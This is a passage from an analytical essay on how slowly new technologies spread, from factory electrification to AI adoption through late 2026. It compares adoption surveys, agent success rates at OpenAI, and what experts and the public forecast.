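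The large gains came from "unit drive", with a motor on every machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, so materials moved through the factory faster. Cranes could run where the shafts had been. Buildings could be lighter and single-storey, and workers could alter one section without stopping the rest. Manufacturers who had switched to electric power often reported 20–30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers, according to an engineering professor's 1901 summary.

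Engineers knew about the main benefit two decades before it showed up in national figures. By 1904 most of them expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large machines, and one was confident that it would "soon" take over for very small ones too. They were right about the direction but expected the change much too early. Group drive was still common at the end of the First World War and had defenders as late as 1926.

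David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay to the cost of abandoning factories that still worked. A new layout usually required a new building, and owners of sound buildings had little reason to pay for one. Electricity also did not become much cheaper in real terms until after 1914–17, and investment in new plants boomed in the 1920s. The table combines their figure for 1919 with Devine's other figures.

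| Decade | Electric motors' share of factory power | Growth in output per hour worked | Growth in output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | Under 5% to 25% | 14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | 25% to just over 50% | 12% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | Just over 50% to 78% | 72% | 52% |

Electric motors gained a similar share of factory power in each of the three decades, but productivity surged only in the last. A forecaster who predicted the spread of motors perfectly, but assumed productivity would rise at the same pace, would have been badly wrong about productivity in the first two decades.

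### Was it really electricity?

David calculated that the growth in electric motors could account statistically for about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. In their later paper, David and Wright gave more weight to wages. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly pay was 50–70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. That gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. Henry Ford's assembly methods were also spreading, though these worked better with electric wiring than with shafts.

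The evidence is also coarse. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, points out that the original records of the manufacturing census no longer exist, so economists have had few figures on individual factories and have mostly had to compare whole industries.

Ristuccia and Solomou raise a broader challenge in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* They compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War and found no general productivity boost from electricity. Across 108 British industries in the early 1930s, the link between electricity use and output per worker was moderate at best.

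This is good evidence against treating the American surge as a general rule. It is weaker evidence against David's explanation of the delay. By Ristuccia and Solomou's own figures, the other four countries used about as much electricity per worker in the mid-1930s as American factories had in 1920, when the American surge was only beginning, so their data may stop too soon to show a similar surge. But David's explanation is hard to refute if its defenders can always say that more time is needed, and steam took a very long time to spread. More than 150 years after the first successful engine of 1712, two-thirds of Britain's steam power was still in coal mining, cotton and metals.

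### Paying first and benefiting later

New factory layouts are an example of complementary investment, the spending on skills, processes and equipment that a new technology needs before it pays off. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this spending can make productivity appear to fall and then rise.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units of output a year. The firm buys new software, and ten employees spend a year redesigning the work around it instead of making goods. Official statistics count all 100 employees but only 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If the redesign is worth what it cost, the firm still produced 100 units' worth, but the statistics leave out the asset it created. The next year everyone goes back to making goods, and the better process lets them make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, though the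 real increase is 15%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official level if the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software had been counted. They had to infer the size of that investment partly from firms' stock-market values, which also depend on how optimistic investors are.

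The dip in productivity is partly real, not just a flaw in the statistics. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used US Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021 and found that manufacturers who introduced AI became less productive at first. For instance, half-finished goods piled up. Early adopters that got through this period later grew faster on average, but leaving out the firms that didn't makes the investment look safer than it was. MIT Sloan quotes McElheran as saying that the disruption is worst for established firms, which fits the history of factories that already had shafts in place.

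A J-curve is easy to misuse in a forecast because its early dip looks the same as the fall in productivity when a firm wastes money on something that will never work. Someone who predicts a later rise needs separate evidence that the new process is better, such as the output gains manufacturers were already reporting in 1901.

### Ogburn's cultural lag

The idea that society needs time to catch up with its machines is much older. William Ogburn called it "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that tools and machines usually change before the laws, customs and institutions that depend on them, and that the mismatch causes harm in the meantime. One of his main examples was industrial accidents. Machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but states only began to pass lasting compensation laws around 1910.

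Ogburn's lag covers changes that no single firm can buy, such as new laws and customs. A factory owner who wanted unit drive could pay for a new building, but an injured worker had to wait for a legislature to change the law. The theory is hard to test because Ogburn had no measure of when a law or custom had caught up, and people often disagree about what catching up would mean.

### Adoption in 166 countries

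*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), the best-known measurement of lags across many technologies, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The average is a poor guide to any particular case, because the lags vary widely. A 2008 draft of the paper reported an average of 47 years, a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. Steamships and railways took about a century to be adopted by half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

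Throughout the period, newer technologies reached countries sooner after their invention. In the draft, the lag was 4.3 years shorter on average for a technology invented ten years later, and this trend was about the same before and after 1950. The trend can't continue forever, because the lag would eventually reach zero.

Comin and Hobijn estimated these lags from the shape of each country's usage curve rather than from recorded dates of first use. They reasoned that growth in use slows as a technology ages, so a country whose growth is slowing faster must have started more recently. They dropped nearly a third of the results because these implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented.

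In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended earlier work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
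| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The trend towards shorter lags is probably real, but the newest figures exaggerate it. The data end in 2023, so nobody could have observed a 30-year lag for a technology from 2009. Solar power's lag is also counted from a laboratory's first silicon cell, while 4G's is counted from the first commercial service, after years of development. The trend also has exceptions, since solar power's lag was longer than the telephone's.

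### First use and depth of use

A country or firm can adopt a technology and still use very little of it. The Connecticut mill with one motor for 1,200 looms had adopted electricity, as had a factory with a motor on every machine.

Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. The figure is about 28% for telephones and 24% for cars. For 4G it is 135%, but that figure counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

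Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived but fell further behind in how much they used them. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies don't spread along the usual logistic curve when the measure includes how much each adopter uses them. The amount of electricity each adopter uses, for example, can keep rising for decades, even after the share of adopters reaches its limit of 100%.

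A forecast that half of all firms will use a technology by a certain year can therefore come true long before the technology has the expected effects.

### Amara's law

People tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, according to a saying usually credited to Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group. If the effect follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off, a forecaster can make both errors without becoming more or less optimistic.

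Suppose a technology spreads according to the Bass model, with the average values for developed countries, and its effects grow in proportion to adoption. An observer correctly expects everyone to have the technology after 25 years but assumes that adoption will rise steadily, by four percentage points a year.

| Years since launch | Expected | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 2% | 18 points too high |
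| 10 | 40% | 24% | 16 points too high |
| 15 | 60% | 81% | 21 points too low |
| 20 | 80% | 98% | 18 points too low |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | None |

The lines cross after about 12 years. In the first decade the technology looks like a failure, and someone who lowers their expectations then will underestimate it even more later.

Whether Amara's law holds depends on how fast the observer expects adoption to grow. On this curve, anyone who expects more than about 5.5 points a year will be too high until adoption is complete, and anyone who expects less than 0.1 points a year will be too low from the start. The law also describes people who start with a big promise and spread it evenly over time, not people who extrapolate from early data. A person who saw 2% adoption after five years and extended that line would expect 6% after 15 years instead of 81%, and would never have overestimated adoption.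 Participants in the experiments on exponential growth made the same error.

Nobody seems to have tested the saying on a large sample of forecasts. Mullins and Fye et al. mostly graded forecasts of when events would happen, not forecasts of one technology's effects at several points in time.

### Fast starts and dead ends

Some technologies come into use almost immediately. Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of December 1895, and doctors were using them on patients within weeks. Many laboratories already had the necessary vacuum tubes and photographic plates, and hospitals didn't have to reorganise before doctors could use X-rays to look for broken bones.

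Other technologies never spread. Concorde, a supersonic airliner built by Britain and France, began carrying passengers in 1976 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. In the 1960s, American officials had expected a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Only two airlines ever flew Concorde in regular service on their own account, with seven aircraft each. It used a lot of fuel, and its sonic boom led governments to ban supersonic flights over land. The airlines retired it in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. Someone applying Amara's law in 1980 would have taken Concorde's slow start as a sign that supersonic travel would later become widespread.

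Studies of diffusion contain few cases like this, because researchers can only fit a curve to a technology that people took up. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries use widely. Their average lag of 41 years therefore measures how long a successful technology takes to arrive, and a forecaster also has to allow for failure. If a new technology had a 50% chance of following the curve in the last table and a 50% chance of never being adopted, its expected adoption after 20 years would be 49% rather than 98%.

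## How far AI had spread by late 2026

By late 2026 more than half of American employees used AI at work, though many did so only a few times a year. Survey estimates of the share of firms using it ranged from 18% to 78%, and most executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity. These figures are compatible because trying a chatbot, using one daily and reorganising a company around AI are different stages of adoption.

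### People who use AI

Around the turn of the year, 64% of American adults had used AI tools at work or at home in the past month, according to *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) by Verasight, a polling company. Half used them at least once a week and 26% used them daily, while 22% never used them. Asked why, 48% of non-users said they hadn't found a use for AI, 37% said they didn't trust it, and only 3% mentioned cost.

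Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most recent figures on AI use at work, from August. The table also shows Gallup's results for February and May, with the May results taken from Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

| Share of US employees who | February 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work a few times a year or more | 50% | 52% | 53% |
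| Use it a few times a week or more | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| Use it daily | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| Say their organisation has adopted AI | 41% | 47% | 49% |

In six months the share of employees using AI at all grew by about 6%, while the share using it daily grew by about 23%. Frequency of use therefore seems to be rising faster than the number of users, although these are small changes in rounded numbers. In August, daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but between 8% and 17% in most other industries.

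Someone who uses AI every day may still use it for only a few minutes. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than two-thirds regularly used AI, but average use was 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Programmers probably use it far more, and the average may have risen since the survey.

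### Was it faster than television?

Verasight calculates that AI spread about twice as fast as television did in the 1950s and four times as fast as mobile phones did in the 1990s. These ratios are unreliable, partly because Verasight counts only two years of AI adoption, although its survey took place three years after the release of ChatGPT. By Verasight's count, mobile phones took eight years to gain as many users, so using three years for AI lowers the mobile phone ratio from four to less than three.

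Verasight's date for television also looks wrong, but this one is too early. It puts 65% ownership in late 1950, when only about 9% of American households had a set. Ownership reached 65% around 1955, nine years after sets went on general sale in 1946. By that count, AI spread about three times as fast as television, not twice as fast.

A bigger problem is that Verasight compares people who used AI at least once in a month with people who owned a television. A television was a major purchase, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Households with a television also used it heavily, for an average of more than four and a half hours a day in 1950. Daily use of AI is a fairer comparison with television ownership. By that measure AI still spread faster, but by a much smaller margin. Daily use had reached 26% of adults after three years, while television took about five years to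 reach a quarter of households.

People already owned the equipment they needed to use AI, just as hospitals and laboratories already owned what they needed to produce X-rays when these were discovered. This gave AI an advantage over television and mobile phones, which needed new transmitters as well as new devices.

Office computers are a better comparison for AI use at work. In 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, about a quarter of American workers used a computer on the job. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT launched, 35% had used generative AI for work in the previous week and 12% had used it every day, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). So AI is probably spreading faster than computers did, but how much faster is unclear because some workers in 1984 were using terminals installed before personal computers existed.

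The next stage took computers much longer. The share of workers using one did not reach about half until 1997. Industrial robots spread even more slowly. EIG, a policy research group, notes that a factory installed the first one in 1961 and only 12% of American manufacturing plants used robots 60 years later.

### From 18% of firms to 78%

Estimates of how many firms use AI differ enormously, even for the same country and the same few months.

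| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms | AI in any business function | 18% of firms |
| The same, weighted by employment | Firms | AI in any business function | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals | Generative AI for one's job | 41% of the workforce |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Executives | Any of seven kinds of AI | 69% of firms |
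| The same, weighted by employment | Executives | Any of seven kinds of AI | 78% |

The Census figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, and the others come from Allen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board.

The measured share of businesses using AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, to about 9.6%. The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and the share rose to 18%. At the earlier pace, two months of growth would have added less than one point, so nearly all of the increase came from the new wording.

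Changing the question made the most difference in manufacturing, where reported use rose by 159%, compared with 47% in professional services. This is probably because a manufacturer that used AI only in its marketing department would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. According to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026), the bureau now also asks about 15 functions and about changes to training and workflow.

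The share of firms that use AI can be much lower than the share of employees who work for such firms. Suppose a town has 99 firms with ten employees each and one firm with 1,000. If only the large firm uses AI, 1% of firms have adopted it, but just over half of employees work for a firm that uses it. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but provide 56% of jobs, and they are also the most likely to use AI.

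Allen thinks the surveys disagree probably mainly because they use different samples and count different units. This explains the gap between the Census figure and the survey of workers well, but it explains the gap with the survey of executives less well. Weighting the Census results by employment raises them from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap with the executive survey's 78%.

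Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the questions and the respondents. The executives chose from a list that included robotics, machine learning for data processing and "other", and a list reminds people of things they might not think of as AI. When the question was only about large language models, the employment-weighted share fell from 78% to 54%. Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. In the Census survey, about one respondent in ten didn't know whether the firm used AI.

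Workers' use of AI can also differ from their firm's. The Census Bureau found that workers used AI for tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some employees had started using it before their employer formally adopted it.

None of these surveys is simply wrong, so forecasters need to say which one will be used to judge their predictions. A prediction that half of American firms would use AI by the end of 2025 was right according to the survey of executives but far off according to the Census Bureau's.

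The Census series is the better guide to change among ordinary firms, and it has moved slowly. The share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. McElheran's *AI Adoption in America* reports that fewer than 6% of firms used any of five AI technologies in 2018, or just over 18% when weighted by employment. The Census Bureau's narrow question still put the share at about 6% in the autumn of 2024. The two surveys asked different questions, but ChatGPT's first two years don't seem to have made much difference to how many firms used AI in production.

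In the Census data, 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds of adopters used it only to help people with tasks, without handing any over completely.

### Few effects on jobs and output so far

In the later version of their survey, Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no effect of AI on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% (less than 0.5% a year), raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. But employees expected AI to add jobs at their firms.

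Other surveys also found few job losses. The Census working paper found AI-related job cuts in only 2% of firms. These cuts were more common in firms that used AI in many functions and had changed their operations around it, so the number may not stay low. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found little sign of a near-term fall in overall employment, but routine clerical jobs were declining while demand for skilled technical staff was growing.

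Workers are more positive about productivity than these results suggest. In May 2026, Gallup found that 65% of employees in organisations with AI thought it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done there. Consultants described the same gap to Axios, with individuals reporting gains that their companies can't find (Peck 2026, *AI's anti-change agents*). One gave the example of software, where AI has sped up writing code but not decisions about what to do with it.

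Peck also quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who says AI has brought "zero financial payoff" to large American companies outside technology. Slok bases this on flat revenue per worker and profit margins at S&P 500 companies other than the seven biggest technology firms. This suggests that AI has not produced a boom, but "zero" is too strong, because firms may have passed savings on to customers or other problems may have cancelled out the gains.

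We shouldn't expect a large effect on output yet. If people used AI for 4% of their working hours, about as much as the executives do, and produced 25% more in those hours, total output would rise by 1%. A 1% rise spread over three years would be very hard to see in national statistics, because productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next.

The small measured effect could be the start of a J-curve or a sign that AI is only modestly useful, and AI is not currently used deeply enough to tell which.

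### Nine minutes or six hours

AI companies should be the easiest places for AI to spread, and some now publish data on how well it does their own work. Naam used these data in November 2026 to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam finds that models at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes, and that the figure for OpenAI, after an adjustment, is 16 minutes. The corresponding estimates from benchmarks are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

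Google has published results for only one period, which isn't enough to show a trend. OpenAI has published more. *Research acceleration* (2026), which it released in November, estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own. The first two rows below come from OpenAI. The last two come from fitting METR's time horizon curve to those results, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

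| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied time horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied time horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last figure matches Naam's, though this may be partly luck, because each curve is based on two results and 16 minutes is far outside the range of both.

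The 80% success horizon hardly changed, which supports Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than benchmarks imply. But the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, which is within the range METR has estimated from its own tasks. On this evidence, AI at OpenAI is succeeding at longer tasks at about the expected pace, but is becoming reliable much more slowly.

There are several reasons not to take the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps literally:

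- METR timed generally skilled programmers, and Naam accepts that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast. If the whole factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink to between three and four.
- Real requests can be vague or impossible. If 15% of them are hopeless, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so even a very good model would have a short horizon. Naam's adjustment for OpenAI tries to allow for this, but nobody knows the exact share.
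- Researchers choose which tasks to delegate. They may give better models harder work, which would hide progress, or learn to avoid tasks that AI does badly, which would exaggerate it. OpenAI itself warned that part of its improvement may come from such changes, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports.
- A program judged the outcomes. In its September report, OpenAI explained that it had used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and had left out the uncertain cases.

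AI can also be useful on tasks it can't finish alone. In the same September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who spends ten minutes helping with a six-hour task still saves most of a day.

These objections make the exact ratios less reliable, but the gap is probably real. Success at OpenAI also depended heavily on the kind of work, which a single time horizon doesn't show. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

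On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on checkable tasks was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

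### AI as a "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They expect AI to do the same, however quickly its methods improve.

They separate four stages: researchers develop better methods, companies turn these into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Faster progress in the first stage doesn't automatically speed up the last. For example, a hospital can't safely hand decisions to AI just because a model does well on medical exams. It has to find out how the system fails with real patients, change how staff work and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Hospitals learn much of this by using the system, which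 takes time.

They also thought early adoption figures exaggerated how much people used AI. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

The main reply is that AI can do some of the work of adoption itself, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's systems, read the company's documents and train the staff. Dwarkesh Patel went further in December 2025, arguing that people mostly use slow diffusion as an excuse for what AI can't yet do. If AI could do a person's job, Patel wrote, firms would find it easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read all their files within minutes.

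This is a strong reply, but bottlenecks limit the speed-up, as they do in AI research. If AI did half the work of a ten-year change ten times as fast, the change would still take five and a half years. The other half might include getting approval from a regulator, waiting for contracts to end and persuading people to give up control. Peck reports that banks are holding back partly because they could be liable if an agent made a purchase that a customer didn't want. A better model would make that mistake less likely, but a bank would still have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

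So far, the figures for the whole economy fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. AI became much more capable between February and August 2026, yet the share of employees who used it several times a week rose by a steady two percentage points a quarter. Most firms that use AI use it narrowly, and few executives report any effect. If AI were already doing much of the work needed to adopt it, we would expect some of these numbers to be speeding up.

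The best evidence of fast adoption comes from OpenAI. The median researcher's daily use of agents there, valued at the list prices customers pay, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, even though the company was already using the technology heavily. But OpenAI's researchers are almost ideal users, since they work largely with code and know the systems better than almost anyone. Software engineering in general has also changed quickly, as Peck notes, which suggests that organisations can adapt fast when AI is good at the work and mistakes are easy to catch.

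That pattern makes it hard to say whether capability or institutions are the main limit elsewhere. The 48% of non-users who told Verasight they hadn't found a use for AI may be waiting for a better product or may not have looked very hard. A firm that won't let an agent work unsupervised may be cautious by habit, or may have noticed that agents still fail at many tasks. Given OpenAI's own figures, caution about reliability looks reasonable.

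If the models become dependable at work that requires judgement, Patel's argument implies that adoption outside software should jump within a year or two, while Narayanan and Kapoor's implies that the Census figures would keep climbing slowly. Their argument also implies that the first firms to reorganise would be new ones with no old way of working to give up.

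## What the public, experts and press expected

The public and the experts expected different things from AI. Polls that compare them are easy to misread because they can involve three separate questions: whether AI is moving too fast, how fast it will advance, and how widely people will use it.

### Too fast, but slower than experts expect

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults about the pace of AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Another 19% thought the pace was about right, and 16% weren't sure.

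In LEAP, the monthly forecasting survey, the median member of the public predicted less progress than the median expert in 71% of comparable forecasts and more in 21%. The table shows some of the differences, with medians in the first three rows and averages in the last two.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 (0.27% in late 2024) | 20% | 12% |
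| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI matters at least as much as electricity or cars by 2040 | 63% | 43% |
| Chance that AI matters at least as much as the printing press by 2040 | 32% | 22% |

These results don't conflict with Pew's. "Too quickly" means faster than a person would like, while a forecast is an estimate of how fast AI will advance. Someone can think AI is advancing too quickly and still expect slower progress than experts do.

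Pew's other results may explain why so many people want AI to slow down. Seven in ten expected it to make their personal information less secure, and two-thirds had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 30 use AI more than older people do, but more of them expected it to harm society (48%, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over).

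We can't be sure the same people hold both views, because Pew and LEAP surveyed different groups. LEAP's public sample consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier studies, reweighted to match the population. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 42% of this sample expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 16% of Pew's respondents. Part of the gap may come from the answer options, since 31% of Pew's respondents chose "equally positive and negative".

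Expert and public forecasts also overlap a lot, which the medians don't show. Murphy and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen expert is 16% more likely than chance to expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public, which means about 58% of the time rather than 50%.

### The share of work that uses AI

The experts' median forecasts were that AI would assist 4% of US work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a page on a prediction market. The first forecast was too low, since Todd reports that the actual share at the end of 2025 was 5.7%. The 18% figure also appears in Murphy and colleagues' report and in *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, so any 80% given as the experts' figure is probably a misprint.

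But the panelists had started from a bad number. The survey told them that AI assisted 2% of work hours, a figure from an early version of a study. A later version put the share in November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The experts had therefore expected the share to double, from 2% to 4%, when it actually grew by roughly 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. They overestimated how fast AI use was growing, even though they underestimated how much people used it. The growth figure is rough because the range for 2024 is so wide, but it weakens the case that forecasters underestimated how fast AI use would spread.

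The new starting point also changes how the forecasts for 2030 look:

| Path from 5.7% at the end of 2025 | Share at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Public's median forecast (12% growth a year) | 10% |
| Straight line, adding 1.6 points a year | about 14% |
| Experts' median forecast (26% growth a year) | 18% |
| Growth continues at about 40% a year | about 30% |

The public's forecast is below even the straight-line projection, so it will probably be too low unless adoption slows soon. The experts' forecast allows for both some compounding and a slowdown, which seems sensible because adoption should follow an S-curve. The median expert was fairly sure of substantial growth, giving a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. A future version of the same study, or a similar one, will settle the question, but another revision could easily change the answer by more than a year's growth.

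LEAP's forecasts about AI companionship may have a similar problem. The median expert expected 15% of American adults to use AI daily for companionship, emotional support or social interaction by 2030, up from 6% at the time of the survey. Yet in Pew's survey only 10% said they ever used chatbots for emotional support, and 4% for companionship. Unless most of those people do so daily, 6% was too high a starting point.

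### Revenue ran ahead of forecasts

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were more clearly too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had already reached $100 billion by July.

Even the *AI 2027* scenario underestimated sales. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. It also overestimated progress in capabilities, which had advanced at only about three-quarters of the projected pace. People who hold the popular belief that adoption is slow would have expected the opposite errors.

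Todd's own forecast may prove too high. He expected the leading AI companies' combined revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, although a lower figure could still fall within his range.

Revenue isn't a good measure of how many people or firms use AI, because a few heavy users can bring in as much as many light ones. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. A customer who used that much would pay $600,000 over 250 working days, as much as 2,500 people with $20 monthly subscriptions pay in a year. This helps explain how revenue could grow so fast while the Census Bureau's share of firms using AI stayed below 20%. The revenue forecasts mainly show that people underestimated how much the heaviest users would spend.

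Forecasts of wider effects did better. Todd and most other forecasters rightly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now.

### Anthropic's staff and everyone else

AI company staff and the public can have very different expectations of AI even when they agree about what it can do today. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's survey of its own staff with the answers of American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

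NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports on two polls from August 2026, one of 10,980 adults by the polling company Morning Consult and an internal one answered by 1,334 Anthropic employees. On average, the employees expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers expected 28%. Even so, 95% of the employees thought Anthropic would employ more people within a year.

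In a follow-up survey of 7,613 adults in September, the public's figure for a Nobel-level discovery was 44%, up five points. With samples this large, the rise is unlikely to be chance. OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem that month, which may have changed some minds, but the surveys can't show that it did.

"Nobel-level discovery" is also open to interpretation. In 2024 two researchers at Google DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. Some people would say AI had already made such a discovery, while others would credit the researchers.

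Anthropic staff and the public mostly agreed about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each group thought it could plan, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff expected AI to do so by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never manage it, compared with no more than 2% of staff.

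TecnoAndroid argues that access to better models can't explain the gap, because it should have affected people's views of the present too. But staff who watch one unreleased model replace another may learn a lot about how fast AI is improving without learning much about what the public can use today.

Anthropic has an interest in these results because it sells AI and, as TecnoAndroid points out, investors value AI companies largely by what they expect future models to do. People who already expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take a job there. The staff may have been sincere, but we shouldn't treat 91% of them agreeing as if it were 1,200 independent judgements.

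Outside Anthropic, too, people who use AI at work expect more from it. The survey asked about eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% thought AI would be able to do at least seven of them by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. Experience may explain part of the gap, though people who expect a lot from AI are probably more willing to try it.

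### Economic growth

Anthropic's researchers also calculated the economic growth that the answers implied. The median implied growth for 2030 was 5.4% among American adults and 17.1% among staff, compared with actual growth of 2.2% in 2025, according to *Anthropic 内部调查*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

People give much lower figures when asked about growth directly. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts in industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median member of the public expected growth of 2.4% a year from 2025 to 2029. The survey took an average of eight hours and showed participants past economic growth rates, which probably kept their answers close to the historical rate. Anthropic instead inferred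 growth from answers to other questions, so its method could produce a figure that few respondents would have chosen themselves.

Karger and colleagues also asked for growth forecasts under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

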